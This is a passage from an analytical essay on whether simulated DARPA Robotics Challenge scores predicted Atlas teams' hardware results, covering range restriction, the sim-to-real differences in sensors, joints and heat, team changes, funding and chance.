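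This causes range restriction, the distortion of a correlation when only entrants who did well on the first test take the second. For example, a university that admits only applicants with top entrance marks will probably find that those marks predict degree results poorly. The admitted students all have similar marks, so their results depend mostly on other differences, and the applicants with poor marks, who might have struggled, have no degree results to compare. Similarly, the correlation among seven of the best teams probably understates how well the VRC would have predicted the hardware ranking of all 26 teams that qualified.

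A standard correction gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. It uses *k*, the spread of scores in the whole field divided by the spread in the selected group:

corrected r = rk / √(1 − r² + r²k²)

The seven VRC scores have a standard deviation of about 10 points. DARPA announced scores only for the top nine teams, so the standard deviation for all 26 is a guess. If the 13 other teams that scored were spread evenly between 1 and 22 points, it would be about 13.7. That makes *k* about 1.4 and raises *r* from 0.85 to 0.91. The correction is modest because IHMC's large lead already gives the seven scores a wide spread.

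I would not put much weight on the second decimal place, or even the first.

The correction assumes that weaker teams would have followed the same straight line as the stronger ones, which can't be quite true. The fitted line reaches zero Trials points at about nine points in simulation, and a team cannot score below zero at the Trials, so the weakest entrants would have clustered near zero.

Selection also hides any team that did badly in simulation but would have done well on hardware, because it never got the chance, so the only visible mistakes were teams that did well in simulation and then badly on hardware. The University of Washington is the obvious candidate for a hidden one, since false accelerations in Gazebo upset its controller and it missed the cut. If there were several such teams, the true relationship would be weaker than the one among the seven, whereas the standard correction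 assumes it is stronger.

JPL's withdrawal does provide a little evidence from just below the cut. Under the original plan, ViGIR would have received the sixth and last robot, and TROOPER, which scored three points fewer in simulation, would have received none. With an Atlas each, TROOPER outscored ViGIR by one point at the Trials, and ViGIR outscored TROOPER by one at the Finals. TROOPER finished in the top eight at the Trials, making it eligible for up to $1 million from DARPA. ViGIR finished outside the top eight and became eligible only because SCHAFT gave up its funding. The three-point gap in simulation evidently did little to predict which team would do better on hardware.

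WPI's results are the best argument for using the simulator to screen teams. IEEE Spectrum lists WPI among the 15 teams that entered without DARPA funding. In the simulated contest, it beat ten of the 11 teams that DARPA had chosen to fund based on their proposals, and six of those 11 finished outside the top nine. WPI then earned seven of eight points at the Finals. Without an open simulated contest, DARPA would have had no reason to give it a robot.

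### Same names, different teams

Treating each row of the table as one team over two years is a simplification, because the teams' membership changed. ViGIR was three organisations during the VRC: TORC Robotics, the Technical University of Darmstadt and Virginia Tech. Oregon State University joined in July 2013 to work on the robot's hands, and Cornell University and Leibniz University Hannover joined before the Finals. Some of the Darmstadt students also qualified a different robot for the Finals and competed as Team Hector against their old team. WPI gained Carnegie Mellon University as a partner. HKU was formed by a merger, so its membership had changed before it worked with a physical robot.

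The ranking largely held, so new members were probably not the most important factor. But the changes in membership may have helped preserve the ranking, because a team that has just done well attracts partners and money more easily.

Funding is a more serious problem, because DARPA allocated it partly by score. IEEE Spectrum reported that every team advancing from the VRC would get $750,000, but DARPA announced only that TROOPER would get "some funding" and HKU "additional funds" out of what JPL had given up. If these two teams, the lowest ranked, did start with less money, their simulated rank partly caused their poor results at the Trials.

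The same flaw affects the link between the Trials and the Finals more strongly. The leading teams at the Trials received support for the next 18 months, but HKU, which scored three points, did not. In October 2014 DARPA still listed HKU as an unfunded team that would have to qualify again in February 2015, while the other six Atlas teams already had their places. HKU's zero at the Finals fits the simulated ranking, but it could also be the result of falling behind, losing support and then falling further behind. The 0.95 correlation between the two physical events is therefore a slightly inflated benchmark.

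### The tasks that both stages shared

Driving made up a third of the simulated score but almost none of the Atlas teams' points at the Trials. IHMC decided at the outset not to attempt it because of the cost and complexity of preparing. ViGIR skipped it to concentrate on object-handling tasks, a decision the team called "fateful" in its report. TRACLabs and HKU did not attempt it either, and MIT tried but scored nothing. WPI earned one point, which was enough for DARPA to name it the best driving team at the event. Only four of the 16 entrants scored on the task, according to Robohub's *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy* (2015).

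The physical task was easier than the simulated one in one respect, because at the Trials the robot started in the vehicle and did not have to climb in. IHMC had found climbing in the hardest part in simulation. But practising the physical task required a real vehicle and risked damaging a real robot, whereas the car in Gazebo was free.

The walking and hose tasks allow a better comparison. The next table shows the Trials points of the four teams that led the VRC, split between the three tasks that had a simulated counterpart and the five that did not.

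| Team | VRC points | Driving | Terrain | Hose | Shared tasks (of 12) | Other tasks (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IHMC | 52 | not attempted | 4 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| WPI | 39 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| MIT | 34 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 11 |
| TRACLabs | 30 | not attempted | 1 | 2 | 3 | 8 |

On the shared tasks, these four teams finished in the same order as in simulation, except that WPI and MIT tied. On the other tasks, WPI fell from second place to last. It took full marks for the valves and two points for the ladder, but none for the debris, the doors or the wall. Its drop in the overall ranking, the largest of any Atlas team, therefore came entirely from tasks the VRC had not tested. This suggests that the choice of tasks may have reduced the simulated ranking's accuracy more than the simulated physics did, but the evidence is limited to four teams with one attempt at each task.

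The ranking held less clearly on individual tasks. In simulation, IHMC finished far ahead of ViGIR on the hose task. At the Trials, IHMC still beat ViGIR, with all four points to ViGIR's two, but WPI, MIT and TRACLabs also got two each. The terrain task at the Trials separated the leading teams much better than the simulated walking course had, where MIT and ViGIR crawled parts of the way.

Driving returned at the Finals in Pomona, where Robohub counted 18 teams that attempted it. The physical Atlas was too big for the driver's seat, so the Atlas teams put it on the passenger's side. IHMC also clamped a handle to the steering wheel, added a second accelerator pedal hydraulically linked to the first, and fitted a step for getting out. Driving had been IHMC's weakest task in simulation. The team completed it at the Finals, but with equipment that had no counterpart in the VRC.

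### The robots that skipped the simulator

SCHAFT won the Trials and KAIST won the Finals, but both had bypassed the VRC, so its ranking could at most have identified the best team with an Atlas. SCHAFT finished the Trials seven points ahead of IHMC, the best Atlas team, and was the best team on four of the eight tasks. Google bought SCHAFT, which then withdrew from the Finals to work on its first commercial product. KAIST completed the Finals course about six minutes faster than IHMC, again the best Atlas team.

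The simulator's coverage had a large gap. According to *Robots Compete in Disaster Scenarios* in Communications of the ACM, nine of the 16 teams at the Trials brought their own robots. So did 16 of the 23 at the Finals, where robots that the simulator had never modelled took five of the top eight places. One belonged to NimbRo Rescue, a University of Bonn team that had not competed at the Trials either. It earned seven points in only 34 minutes.

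The Atlas teams did better on average than the other teams at the Trials. The seven Atlas teams scored 78 points in total, an average of 11, while the nine others also scored 78, an average of just under 9. All three teams that scored nothing had built their own robots. The VRC may therefore have ruled out the weakest entrants, but the Atlas teams also had a working robot from an experienced manufacturer, and we can't tell from the scores how much each advantage helped.

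A single team's dramatic improvement can greatly reduce how well one test predicts another, even when both use physical robots. KAIST scored eight points at the Trials, tying with ViGIR for ninth place, and won the Finals eighteen months later. Eleven teams competed in both events under more or less the same name. The correlation between their Trials and Finals rankings is 0.62, but it rises to 0.95 if KAIST is excluded.

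No Atlas team made a leap like that. The Atlas teams may have had less room to improve, because they all depended on the same manufacturer for the robot's body, while KAIST's robot could switch between walking and rolling on wheels. Seven teams may also have been too few for such a surprise to occur.

Few published comparisons of the stages exist, and Robohub's covers only the two physical ones, the 2013 Trials and the 2015 Finals. Robohub lists the top six teams at each and says the placings did not change much. As it points out, IHMC, Carnegie Mellon's CHIMP and RoboSimian kept second, third and fifth place. But first place went from SCHAFT to KAIST, and Robohub does not mention that KAIST had placed ninth at the Trials.

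JPL is the only entrant with both a simulated Atlas score and physical results from its own robot. It came fifth in the VRC, the Trials and the Finals, but among the teams that had competed in the simulator it rose from fifth to third at the Trials and second at the Finals, overtaking WPI, MIT and TRACLabs. Adding JPL to the seven Atlas teams, with HKU at 23 points, lowers the correlation between the VRC and the Trials from 0.90 to 0.84, and between the VRC and the Finals from 0.96 to 0.83. JPL had merged two projects by then, so its people had changed along with its robot, but the drop is what one would expect if the seven teams' simulated and physical results agreed partly because they all used the same robot.

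## What the simulated Atlas left out

The Atlas teams had practised on a simulated robot with more exact joints and cleaner sensors than the real one. MIT received its Atlas on 12 August 2013 and ViGIR on 27 August, about four months before the Trials. *An Architecture for Online Affordance-based Perception and Whole-body Planning*, MIT's account of that period by Fallon, Kuindersma and colleagues, describes the simulated model as "kinematically and dynamically perfect". Its dimensions, masses and joint movements were exactly those that MIT's software assumed, and its sensors had almost no noise. The Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) says the primary challenge in moving from the VRC to the Trials was to understand and correct the differences between the simulated and real robots.

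The differences caused more trouble for the arms and hands than for walking. IHMC used its VRC walking interface unchanged in the Trials, but its arm interface was no longer good enough, mostly because of sensor noise and errors that Gazebo had not modelled accurately.

### Sensors

The operators at the Trials worked out of sight of the robot, so any error in the sensor data distorted their view of the task. One source of error was that the real Atlas's head, which carried the main cameras and the laser scanner, had its own clock. In simulation, the cameras, scanner and joint sensors shared one. If the clocks differ while the robot is moving, the software matches each laser reading with the wrong robot position and puts the object in the wrong place. The head sent out an electrical pulse every second, and the robot recorded when it had last received one. IHMC changed the signal to carry the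 head's time, so that its software could recalculate the offset between the clocks at each pulse.

The scanner's rotation distorted the data too. This laser scanner measures distances along a line, and a motor turns it so that successive lines cover the scene. The simulator treated each line as a snapshot. The real scanner kept turning while it measured the 1,081 points in a line, so the first and last points came from slightly different directions. IHMC's software used the scanner's position at the start and end of each line to estimate its position for every point in between, and allowed for the movement of the robot's body. MIT also had to correct a slight misalignment in its scanner that made the ground and other flat surfaces appear double.

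Real laser beams also have some width. When part of the beam hit the rim of a valve and the rest hit the wall behind it, the scanner returned a distance in between. These false points trailed from the rim back to the wall, so operators could not easily see where the valve ended, and they needed to know this to place the robot's hand behind it. Clutter made the problem worse, especially in the debris task. IHMC coloured the points by distance to help the operator judge how thick an object was, but left the false points in the image.

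Other sensing problems came from the outdoor site. Strong shadows made the camera images hard to read, so MIT relied on the laser, which updated the operator's view less than once a second. Wind interfered with starting up the sensor that measures the robot's acceleration and rotation. While practicing, MIT's operators had listened through a microphone on the robot to check that the drill was running. At the Trials, the wind and the crowd drowned out the motor, so they requested a high-resolution picture of the drill's switch instead.

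### Arms and joints

A robot calculates its hand's position from the angles of its joints, so small errors in those angles add up. A one-degree error at the shoulder shifts the estimated position of a hand 70 cm away by more than a centimetre. According to IHMC, the manufacturer had calibrated the arm joints only crudely, and the error changed with the arm's posture. The operators' display therefore showed the arm in the wrong place.

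IHMC attached a patterned target to the end of each arm, moved the arm in front of the robot's camera, and calculated which joint corrections best explained the images. The sum of the squared errors fell by a factor of 2,700, equivalent to a reduction of about 50 times in the typical error. MIT did much the same with motion-capture cameras, which track reflective markers. It looked for the set of corrections *q*<sub>c</sub> that minimised

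Σ ‖φ(*q*<sub>i</sub> + *q*<sub>c</sub>) − *x*<sub>i</sub>‖²

Here *q*<sub>i</sub> are the joint angles the robot reported in pose *i*, and *x*<sub>i</sub> are the marker positions the cameras measured. The function φ calculates where the markers should be for a given set of angles. The calibration reduced the average error in the hand's position from more than 3 cm to about 0.5 cm. Switching the robot off and on could disturb the calibration, so MIT also wrote a start-up routine that moved the joints to known end points and updated the corrections.

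The drill's power button was so small that even an error of half a centimetre mattered. Fallon and colleagues found that the remaining errors in the arm and the sensor data made automatic movements at this scale unreliable, so an operator manually guided the robot's pointer to the button. *Bridging the gap between Operator Intent and Robot Execution*, Fallon's shorter reflection on the Trials, adds that better joint and force sensing in the arms had to wait for a new version of the robot.

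The arm joints also had a lot of static friction, the resistance that a motor must overcome before a joint starts to move. IHMC had intended to control the arms by commanding forces, but the friction made this hard. The team switched to commanding positions, which the arms followed accurately but jerkily. It then combined the two methods, which slightly increased errors but made movement smoother and reduced accidental collisions.

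The real robot also had slack in its joints (backlash), slightly flexible limbs and communication delays, which could make it shake. When a measurement arrives late, the controller corrects an error that has already changed. The correction overshoots, the next one overshoots in the other direction, and the robot starts to vibrate. IHMC called this "rumbling" and reduced it by filtering the measurements, compensating for the slack and making the controller respond less strongly to joint speed. MIT had a related problem with noisy speed readings from some arm joints. The readings had a standard deviation of more than 3 radians per second (about 170 degrees per second), so the team filtered them heavily.

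ViGIR's experience was similar. TORC Robotics reports that the team used similar control methods in Gazebo and on the robot, but with completely different settings for how strongly the controllers responded. Members far from the robot used the simulator to test program logic, the operators' interface and the order of steps in a task, while colleagues in the Virginia laboratory tuned the controls on the hardware. Visiting researchers from the French laboratory LIRMM tried to plan ViGIR's ladder climb with a method that had worked on another humanoid, HRP-2. The method failed because Gazebo's model of Atlas was too inaccurate, and there was no time to calibrate a better model before the Trials.

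*No Falls, No Resets* (Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, 2015) describes how WPI-CMU handled modelling errors differently, by correcting for them while the robot was operating. The software compared the body's motion with a simple model's prediction, treated any difference as an outside force, and compensated for it. As a result, the team needed very little tuning of its model of the robot's mass.

### Walking

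Walking on uneven ground was easier on the real robot than MIT had expected. MIT had anticipated difficulty because the robot had to choose its footsteps from imperfect sensor data, but the laser produced excellent maps of the ground, and the walking controllers needed relatively little adaptation. MIT was one of only three teams to finish the terrain course at the Trials.

The robot finished slowly, though. The software's estimate of its position drifted by about 2 cm per step, enough for a toe to catch the edge of a cinder block. MIT therefore planned only a few steps at a time and then measured the terrain again. The robot took 71 steps in 27 plans, most two steps long, and stood still for half the run while the operator prepared the next plan. Fallon and colleagues estimate that continuous walking would have been five times as fast.

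The simulated ground also allowed movements that no real robot could make. In Servo Magazine's *DARPA interviews*, an IHMC member recalls that some teams exploited a bug in how Gazebo handled contact with the ground. A robot could lie down, wiggle its joints and slide forward, which let teams avoid walking altogether in some tasks.

The simulator was of little use for work with hands after the VRC. IHMC planned to use hands made by iRobot, but the Gazebo model became unstable whenever the team added them, and the model's incorrect finger joints turned the fingertips the wrong way. The team sometimes got Gazebo stable enough to test walking, but never stable enough to practise handling objects.

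### Strength, wear and heat

The real robot's knees were weak. The further a knee bends, the more torque, or turning force, it needs to hold up the body, and IHMC's robot sometimes collapsed when it crouched under load. This was a particular risk in the debris task, where the robot had to reach objects near the ground. The team limited how far the supporting knee could bend, based on the load it carried. A knee also occasionally collapsed when the robot was at its normal height, without reaching any known limit, and those failures were harder to explain or prevent.

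Tendons moved the fingers of the iRobot hands and rubbed against an edge inside the hand until they broke. Internal knots failed too. IHMC rounded the edge, which made the tendons last much longer, but iRobot had no spare hands to sell or lend, so repairs still interrupted practice. The team decided to use simple hooks wherever it could. At the Trials, its robot used two hooks for the doors, one hand and one hook for the wall, hose and valves, and two hands only for the debris. MIT lost three minutes of its half-hour drilling run because a hand would not close, and later found damaged wiring that made the electrical connection intermittent.

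Heat became a problem after Boston Dynamics rebuilt the robots in early 2015 and fitted electric forearms, whose motors shut down automatically if they got too hot. On the second day of the Finals, MIT had completed every task up to the wall and was ahead of teams that had started up to half an hour earlier. Its robot then pushed the drill too hard against the wall, and its wrist heated up. The operators backed off to prevent a shutdown. When they tried again, the bit slipped out during the cut, and the drill's five-minute safety timer switched the drill off before they could recover. The robot then tried to punch through the drywall but failed.

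The forearms on WPI-CMU's Atlas also overheated. Team members believe they could have avoided the shutdowns by planning for heat as carefully as for movement. In *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues point out that SCHAFT and KAIST, the winners of the two physical events, had both put a lot of work into managing heat.

The upgrade also made the robots break down more often. IHMC describes the Atlas it used for the Trials as extremely robust and repeatable, and ViGIR's had only some leaks and a broken cable before the team travelled to Florida. In 2015, WPI-CMU's robot ran for hours or at most days between failures, and its two forearms rarely worked at the same time. ViGIR needed three replacement arms that spring. Boston Dynamics' new software interface was also incompatible with the existing simulation, so ViGIR had to maintain separate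 models for simulation and hardware for several months.

### IHMC's falls

IHMC's robot fell at both physical events. At the Trials, it fell during the valve task. One part of the team's final report lists this fall among the unexplained knee collapses at normal height, but another part gives a more detailed and probably more reliable explanation. The robot had been squatting to reach the valves with its knees at their torque limits, and the team knew its right knee was likely to fail. The operators forgot to stand the robot up before it walked.

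At the Finals, the robot fell twice on the first day. It first fell while stepping down from a high, flat cinder block to a tilted one. In such a step, the ankle of the rear leg can reach the end of its range. The robot's weight then shifts to the front edge of the foot, and the controller can no longer keep its balance. IHMC knew of this problem and had special settings for steep steps, which changed the robot's lean and raised its body so that the ankle bent less. The operators did not realise that this step required them.

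The second fall, on the stairs, had several causes. The team was short of time after the first fall and was rushing. The robot's body was oscillating, which the team attributed to damage from the first fall, and a bug in the stair-climbing code later turned up in the log. The two falls also shifted part of the robot's chest and threw off its calibration. A team whose robot fell in the VRC lost only time, but with the physical robot one fall made another more likely.

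IHMC had succeeded at each task more than 80 per cent of the time in the laboratory and in practice at the site, but a perfect run at the Finals required eight successes in a row. If each task had exactly an 80 per cent chance of success, independent of the others, the robot would complete a perfect run only 17 per cent of the time. Even at 95 per cent per task, about a third of runs would include at least one failure.

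On the second day, the team fixed the bug, used the right settings on the cinder blocks, moved more slowly and completed the course. The robot then fell during a victory display, which Atkeson and colleagues jokingly call "excessive celebration". According to a caption in Popular Science's *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust*, a hip damaged in the previous day's falls made the robot lurch before it lost power. But according to WPI-CMU's conference paper, IHMC had managed to get the damage repaired, so the cause is uncertain.

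### What the teams reported after the Finals

Atkeson and colleagues asked the competing teams to explain the falls, failed tasks, long pauses and operator errors, then combined the replies with what they saw at the event and on video. They did this partly because the two Carnegie Mellon teams disagreed about why CHIMP fell.

Participation was voluntary, and the teams' accounts do not count every failure or record how often each operation succeeded. They are good evidence that certain problems occurred but much weaker evidence of how common each one was. The analysts had also competed in the event.

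According to the reports, each of the top six teams made a major operator error that led to a fall, a reset, a long delay or a failed task. WPI-CMU, which came seventh, was describing the teams that beat it, but the accounts from IHMC and MIT support its finding. On the first day, MIT's robot fell face first out of the car because the program that pressed the accelerator was still active when the robot began to get out. MIT calls this a human programming error, while WPI-CMU counts it as an operator error. The two categories can overlap because an operator following a checklist or a programmer adding an automatic check could prevent some of the same mistakes.

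Time pressure mattered because it led people to make mistakes. Atkeson and colleagues found no evidence that any robot fell because it was moving too fast to control.

Small changes could also disrupt a routine that had worked in practice runs. KAIST had trouble with a drill bit slightly longer than the one it had used at home, and CHIMP had trouble with differences in friction. WPI-CMU had to adjust several settings that had been stable on its replica of the course, perhaps because the robot was running on a battery for the first time. The Japanese team AIST-NEDO's robot fell as it left the rough terrain because its estimate of the ground's height was off by 4 cm.

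Hardware also failed during the runs. WPI-CMU's right forearm broke on the second day just as the robot started to cut the wall. The loose forearm wedged the drill into the wall and pushed the robot backwards. The team's software, which was estimating the outside force on the robot, detected that the robot was about to lose its balance. It stopped the arm but kept the balance controller running, and the operator then moved the robot to safety. After ViGIR's robot opened the door, its hydraulic pump shut down and the robot collapsed.

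IHMC, MIT and WPI-CMU all had software bugs that caused falls or poor performance in the Finals, despite extensive testing in simulation and with real robots on replica courses. MIT's robot fell on the second day because its controller mishandled the robot's heading. Headings of 180 and −180 degrees are the same direction, but a program that does not account for this can treat a tiny turn as a full rotation.

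### Would more simulation have helped?

Atkeson and colleagues do not believe more simulated tests would have made a substantial difference. They think WPI-CMU, and probably other teams, would have gained more from extra time with the real robot on a replica course. They argue mainly that models omit too much of what can go wrong. They list errors they have met even with simple robots, including wrong masses, bending parts, loose bearings, variable delays, ageing materials, and friction that changes with dirt or leaking oil. They suggest that reliable robots may require vastly more testing in varied real environments, as cars do, and acknowledge that this would be hugely expensive.

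This argument is strong for friction, heat and wear, but weaker for some of the software bugs. MIT's heading error, for example, did not depend on a subtle physical effect, so even a crude simulator could have exposed it if a test had turned the robot through the critical angle under the same conditions. Repeating the tests that MIT was already running might not have helped.

IHMC put more trust in simulation after the Finals. During an extra year of research, it developed a procedure for turning failures on the real robot into permanent software tests:

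1. The team recorded the robot's state, the controller's internal values and synchronised video, then used them to look for the cause of a failure.
2. It tried to reproduce the failure in simulation. If it could not, it changed the simulation to match the real conditions as closely as possible.
3. It wrote a test that recreated the failure, and revised the controller until it passed both this test and all the earlier ones.
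4. It checked the revised controller on the real Atlas.

The third step is called regression testing because it checks that a change has not brought back an old fault. IHMC also required new features to pass in simulation before anyone tried them on the robot. An operator then looked for unusual situations that might make them fail. For features that had to be especially reliable, the team sometimes brought in an untrained operator, who was likely to use the robot in ways the programmers had not expected.

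IHMC already had automated regression tests before the Trials, but they did not prevent the stair-climbing bug at the Finals. The later procedure improved on those tests by using real failures to correct the simulator as well as the controller. The team then got Atlas to walk on the narrow edges of tilted cinder blocks, both in simulation and on hardware. But the team worked in ideal laboratory conditions and did not publish failure rates before and after the change, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

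The two positions are compatible, because WPI-CMU doubted that more simulation would have revealed the problems before the Finals, while IHMC used simulation mainly to stop known problems from happening again. The table sorts the main failures by what a simulator would have needed to reproduce them.

| Failure | What the simulation would need | Could it reveal the problem in advance? |
|---|---|---|
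| Mismatched clocks, distorted scans and false laser points | Realistic sensor timing and beam width | Yes |
| Joint offsets, static friction, slack and shaking | Measurements from the real robot, or a wide range of plausible values | Yes, but the exact settings would still need tuning on hardware |
| Knees collapsing in a deep squat | Correct torque limits | Yes |
| Overheating forearms | A model of how the motors heat up and cool down | Yes |
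| IHMC's fall on the cinder blocks | Correct ankle limits and a test of that step | Yes |
| MIT's heading error | A test that included the critical angle | Yes, even with crude physics |
| Longer drill bit | Tools of different lengths | Only if someone thought to vary the length |
| Forgotten steps by operators | Full rehearsals with people under time pressure | Partly |
| Damaged wiring, broken forearm or failed pump | Deliberately simulated breakdowns | It could test the response, but not predict the breakdown |

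Simulating breakdowns beforehand could have helped teams at the Finals. MIT had planned to do every task with its robot's right arm, but the robot's first fall left that arm limp. The operators switched to the left arm and still scored seven points that day, skipping only the drill task because the drill took two hands to turn on. WPI-CMU had also chosen a two-handed method for the drill, and later called it a big mistake because one of the robot's forearms was so often broken. Either team could have disabled an arm in simulation and practised the alternatives without risking the robot.

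Teams could not use a simulator to estimate how often to expect such a breakdown. They had to run the actual robot, and the upgrade in early 2015 left them just a few months to do so. A robot that fails at random once every ten hours on average has about a 10 per cent chance of failing during a one-hour run, while one that fails every three hours has a 28 per cent chance.

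## Why the order could hold when much of the software did not carry over

The Atlas teams finished in much the same order in simulation and on hardware, although they replaced or reworked important parts of their software in between. Those changes should have disturbed the order if it depended on the same programs running well in both places. Either something else carried over from June 2013 to June 2015, or the agreement was partly luck.

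### What the teams kept and what they replaced

The biggest replacement was in walking control, the software that turns planned footsteps into joint movements and keeps the robot upright. The Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) won the simulated contest with its own controller, but its version for the real robot wasn't ready in time to qualify for the Trials. IHMC assigned a separate group to connect its operator interface to the controller that Boston Dynamics supplied with every Atlas, and used that controller to pass the qualification, its first official test on hardware.

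IHMC later went back to its own controller and kept Boston Dynamics' controller for diagnosis. When the robot behaved oddly, the team restarted it with that controller. If it still behaved oddly, the hardware was probably at fault.

At least two other Atlas teams relied on the supplied software during the events. It offered a slow, precise stepping mode and a faster walking mode. Fallon and colleagues explain that MIT avoided the faster mode at the Trials because it was much less accurate and predictable. TRACLabs was still using Boston Dynamics' behaviours at the Finals and had problems with them, according to Atkeson and colleagues. By then the three best Atlas teams had all written their own controllers. *Director* (Marion, Fallon and colleagues) describes MIT's, and *Optimization based controller design and implementation for the Atlas robot* (Feng, Xinjilefu and colleagues) describes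 WPI-CMU's.

Planning software and operator interfaces carried over better. MIT's system at the Trials consisted mainly of software from the simulated stage. MIT moved its terrain-mapping software to the real robot unchanged, along with the program that calculates the joint angles needed to put a hand in a given place. The tool for fitting virtual models to objects was new, as were various controllers and some task-specific planning interfaces. ViGIR kept the basic design of its operator station, its footstep and arm planners, its approach to grasping and its low-bandwidth communications software. Kohlbrecher and colleagues say the team had designed its interface from the start for harder and less familiar places than the simulated contest required.

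IHMC kept its walking interface but had to rework and substantially extend the one for the arms. The real Atlas could not turn its head sideways, so the team merged pictures from two wide-angle chest cameras into the operator's view. Coloured markers showed when a joint was near its limit. To send the robot through a door, the operator lined up a virtual door with the camera image and clicked on it.

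Some of the software that carried over to the Trials was no longer in use by the Finals. MIT built a new operator interface, called Director. According to MIT, Boston Dynamics moved all the computing onto the robot in January 2015, so the team had to divide its programs among three onboard computers. Two months later the robot got new arms with an extra joint.

### Four possible explanations

Each of the explanations below could be partly right. The evidence we would expect to find depends on which one was the main cause.

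| Possible main cause | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Software that carried over | Teams that kept more of it hold their places better, and results agree best on tasks where it stayed the same |
| The skill, staffing and practice of the team | Teams hold their places even after rewriting their software, and move when their people change |
| Robots and money won in simulation | Well-supported teams pull ahead, and the order among equally supported teams is loose |
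| Chance | Another group of teams would show much weaker agreement |

### Did the surviving software do it?

Operator interfaces earned many of the points in simulation and were among the parts that carried over best, so carried-over software must have helped the order hold. But the record does not suggest that it was the main reason. ViGIR kept much of its software and still finished fifth or sixth of the seven Atlas teams each time. MIT replaced both its interface and its walking control between the Trials and the Finals, and was the second-best Atlas team at both events.

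IHMC's hose results show how little one could learn about a program from its success in simulation. In simulation, the team earned full marks in four of its five hose runs. In its laboratory, the real robot threaded the hose onto the spigot only once and failed many times. The team then earned all four points at the Trials, which it called a pleasant surprise. The two contest scores nearly match, even though the robot mostly failed in practice between them.

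Design ideas lasted longer than code. IHMC developed its interface using Coactive Design, a method that treats the operator and the robot as interdependent. The operator should be able to see what the robot is doing, predict what it will do next and redirect it. Calvert recalls in an IHMC dissertation, *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026), that at the DRC the robot got out of the car by a fixed sequence of motions and the operators checked a preview of each one. IHMC's scripts had worked the same way in simulation.

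Calvert cites an analysis that credits the method for IHMC's success. This is an insider's judgement, since he joined IHMC during its preparations for the DRC and a leading figure behind the method sat on his dissertation committee. There was also no comparison team that matched IHMC in everything except how it designed its interface. But if the method deserves even part of the credit, that credit belongs to the people as much as to the software, because a team can rewrite all its software and still apply the same method.

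Walking control at Carnegie Mellon developed in a similar way. *Online Hierarchical Optimization for Humanoid Control* (2018), a thesis by one of Atkeson's students, describes a two-level design that produced fast walking and rough-terrain walking in simulation. The researchers used the same architecture for the real Atlas, but they still had to develop controllers for the robot.

### Did the teams themselves do it?

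If team skill drove both results, the ranking could hold even when teams replaced their software, because strong teams are also better at replacing it. The Finals fit this explanation well, since the three leading Atlas teams had written their own controllers, while TRACLabs, in fourth, depended on Boston Dynamics' behaviours.

Practice probably mattered as much as programming. IHMC rehearsed heavily before both the simulated contest and the Trials. Atkeson and colleagues entered the DRC believing that the robots were the main difficulty, but later concluded that it was the operators, who accounted for the robots' good performance as well as for many of their failures.

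If people were the main cause, changing the people should have changed the results. Two teams provide a rough test.

In October 2012 DARPA chose to fund Team Steel, a Carnegie Mellon group led by Christopher Atkeson, according to *Two Carnegie Mellon teams get nod to compete in DARPA Robotics Challenge* (2012). Team Steel finished outside the top nine in the simulated contest, while WPI, which had no DARPA money, came second. WPI says the two universities began working together that summer. WPI's *A Robotics Showdown* puts the team at 23 members from WPI and nine from Carnegie Mellon by the Trials. Carnegie Mellon University (2013) names Atkeson and ten current or recent students and postdocs.

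Those newcomers included all four people who wrote the paper on the controllers that WPI-CMU used at the Finals. So one of the best Atlas performances in Pomona depended on people whose own entry had not qualified in simulation. They may be the closest recorded case to a false negative, because they did poorly on the simulated test and then did well with a real robot, though only after joining a team that had passed. WPI's seven points at the Finals are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that the June 2013 team's skill persisted.

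The Carnegie Mellon members had already joined WPI's team by the Trials, where it slipped from second among the Atlas teams to a tie for third. WPI alumnus Matt DeDonato led the team both before and after they joined. It would therefore be an overstatement to say that Carnegie Mellon rescued WPI.

HKU, the other case, was a merger of two teams that had finished just above and just below TROOPER in simulation. If the merger had pooled their abilities, HKU should have done at least as well as TROOPER, but it scored a third as many points at the Trials. Perhaps the two groups lost time learning to work together. They may also have had less money, so we can't tell from HKU's score whether the problem was the people or the funding.

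### Did the prizes do it?

These teams received a robot because they did well in simulation, and without one they would have had no physical score. But all seven received an Atlas, so the robots cannot explain the order among them.

The effect of the prize money is harder to trace, because TROOPER and HKU may have received less than the other teams. The cleanest comparison is among the other five, which won their places outright and apparently on equal terms. Their hardware rankings still mostly matched their simulation rankings, with a rank correlation of 0.82 at the Trials and 0.90 at the Finals. Unequal prizes might explain the lowest rankings, but not why IHMC finished ahead of ViGIR.

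Funding from before the simulated contest is a more interesting possible explanation. IEEE Spectrum's list of entrants shows that IHMC, MIT, TRACLabs and ViGIR already had DARPA funding, while WPI, TROOPER and both of HKU's parent teams did not. If WPI is left out, the funded teams outranked the unfunded ones both in simulation and at the Finals. Early funding could have improved both results by paying for staff. But DARPA awarded it based on written proposals, so it may only show which teams already looked strong.

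DARPA tied its next round of funding to the results of the Trials, and ViGIR became eligible only when SCHAFT gave up its share. TORC Robotics labels January to April 2014 "Downtime" in its account and the following months "Restart". If ViGIR was waiting for money, it lost four of the 17 months before the Finals because of its low rank at the December Trials.

### How much was luck?

Chance alone is an unlikely explanation, because the probability of so close a match between the simulated ranking and the Finals was about one in 300. Even among the five teams with equal prizes, only five of the 120 possible orders, or about 4 per cent, match the simulated ranking as well as the Finals did. Luck could still have made a moderate relationship look strong.

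Some arithmetic suggests that it did. Suppose that the skill of the team is the only thing linking two contests. The correlation between the two sets of scores then equals the correlation of the first set with skill multiplied by the correlation of the second set with skill:

r<sub>simulation, Trials</sub> = r<sub>simulation, skill</sub> × r<sub>Trials, skill</sub>

Teams' points in the simulated contest and the Trials correlate at 0.85. If skill alone explained this, points in each contest would have to correlate with skill at about 0.92. That is high for the Trials, where a team had one attempt at each task and a weak knee or a forgotten command could make the robot fall. If the true correlation between the contests were 0.5, which a sample of seven teams is too small to rule out, a correlation with skill of 0.71 in each would be enough.

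The most plausible explanation is therefore that the order held mainly because of skill and practice, with some help from lasting interfaces and design ideas. Funding may have widened the gap at the bottom, and luck probably made the order hold more neatly than it would in a repeat. The evidence for this weighting is circumstantial, and giving more credit to the surviving software would also be defensible.

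### Predicting a team and predicting a program

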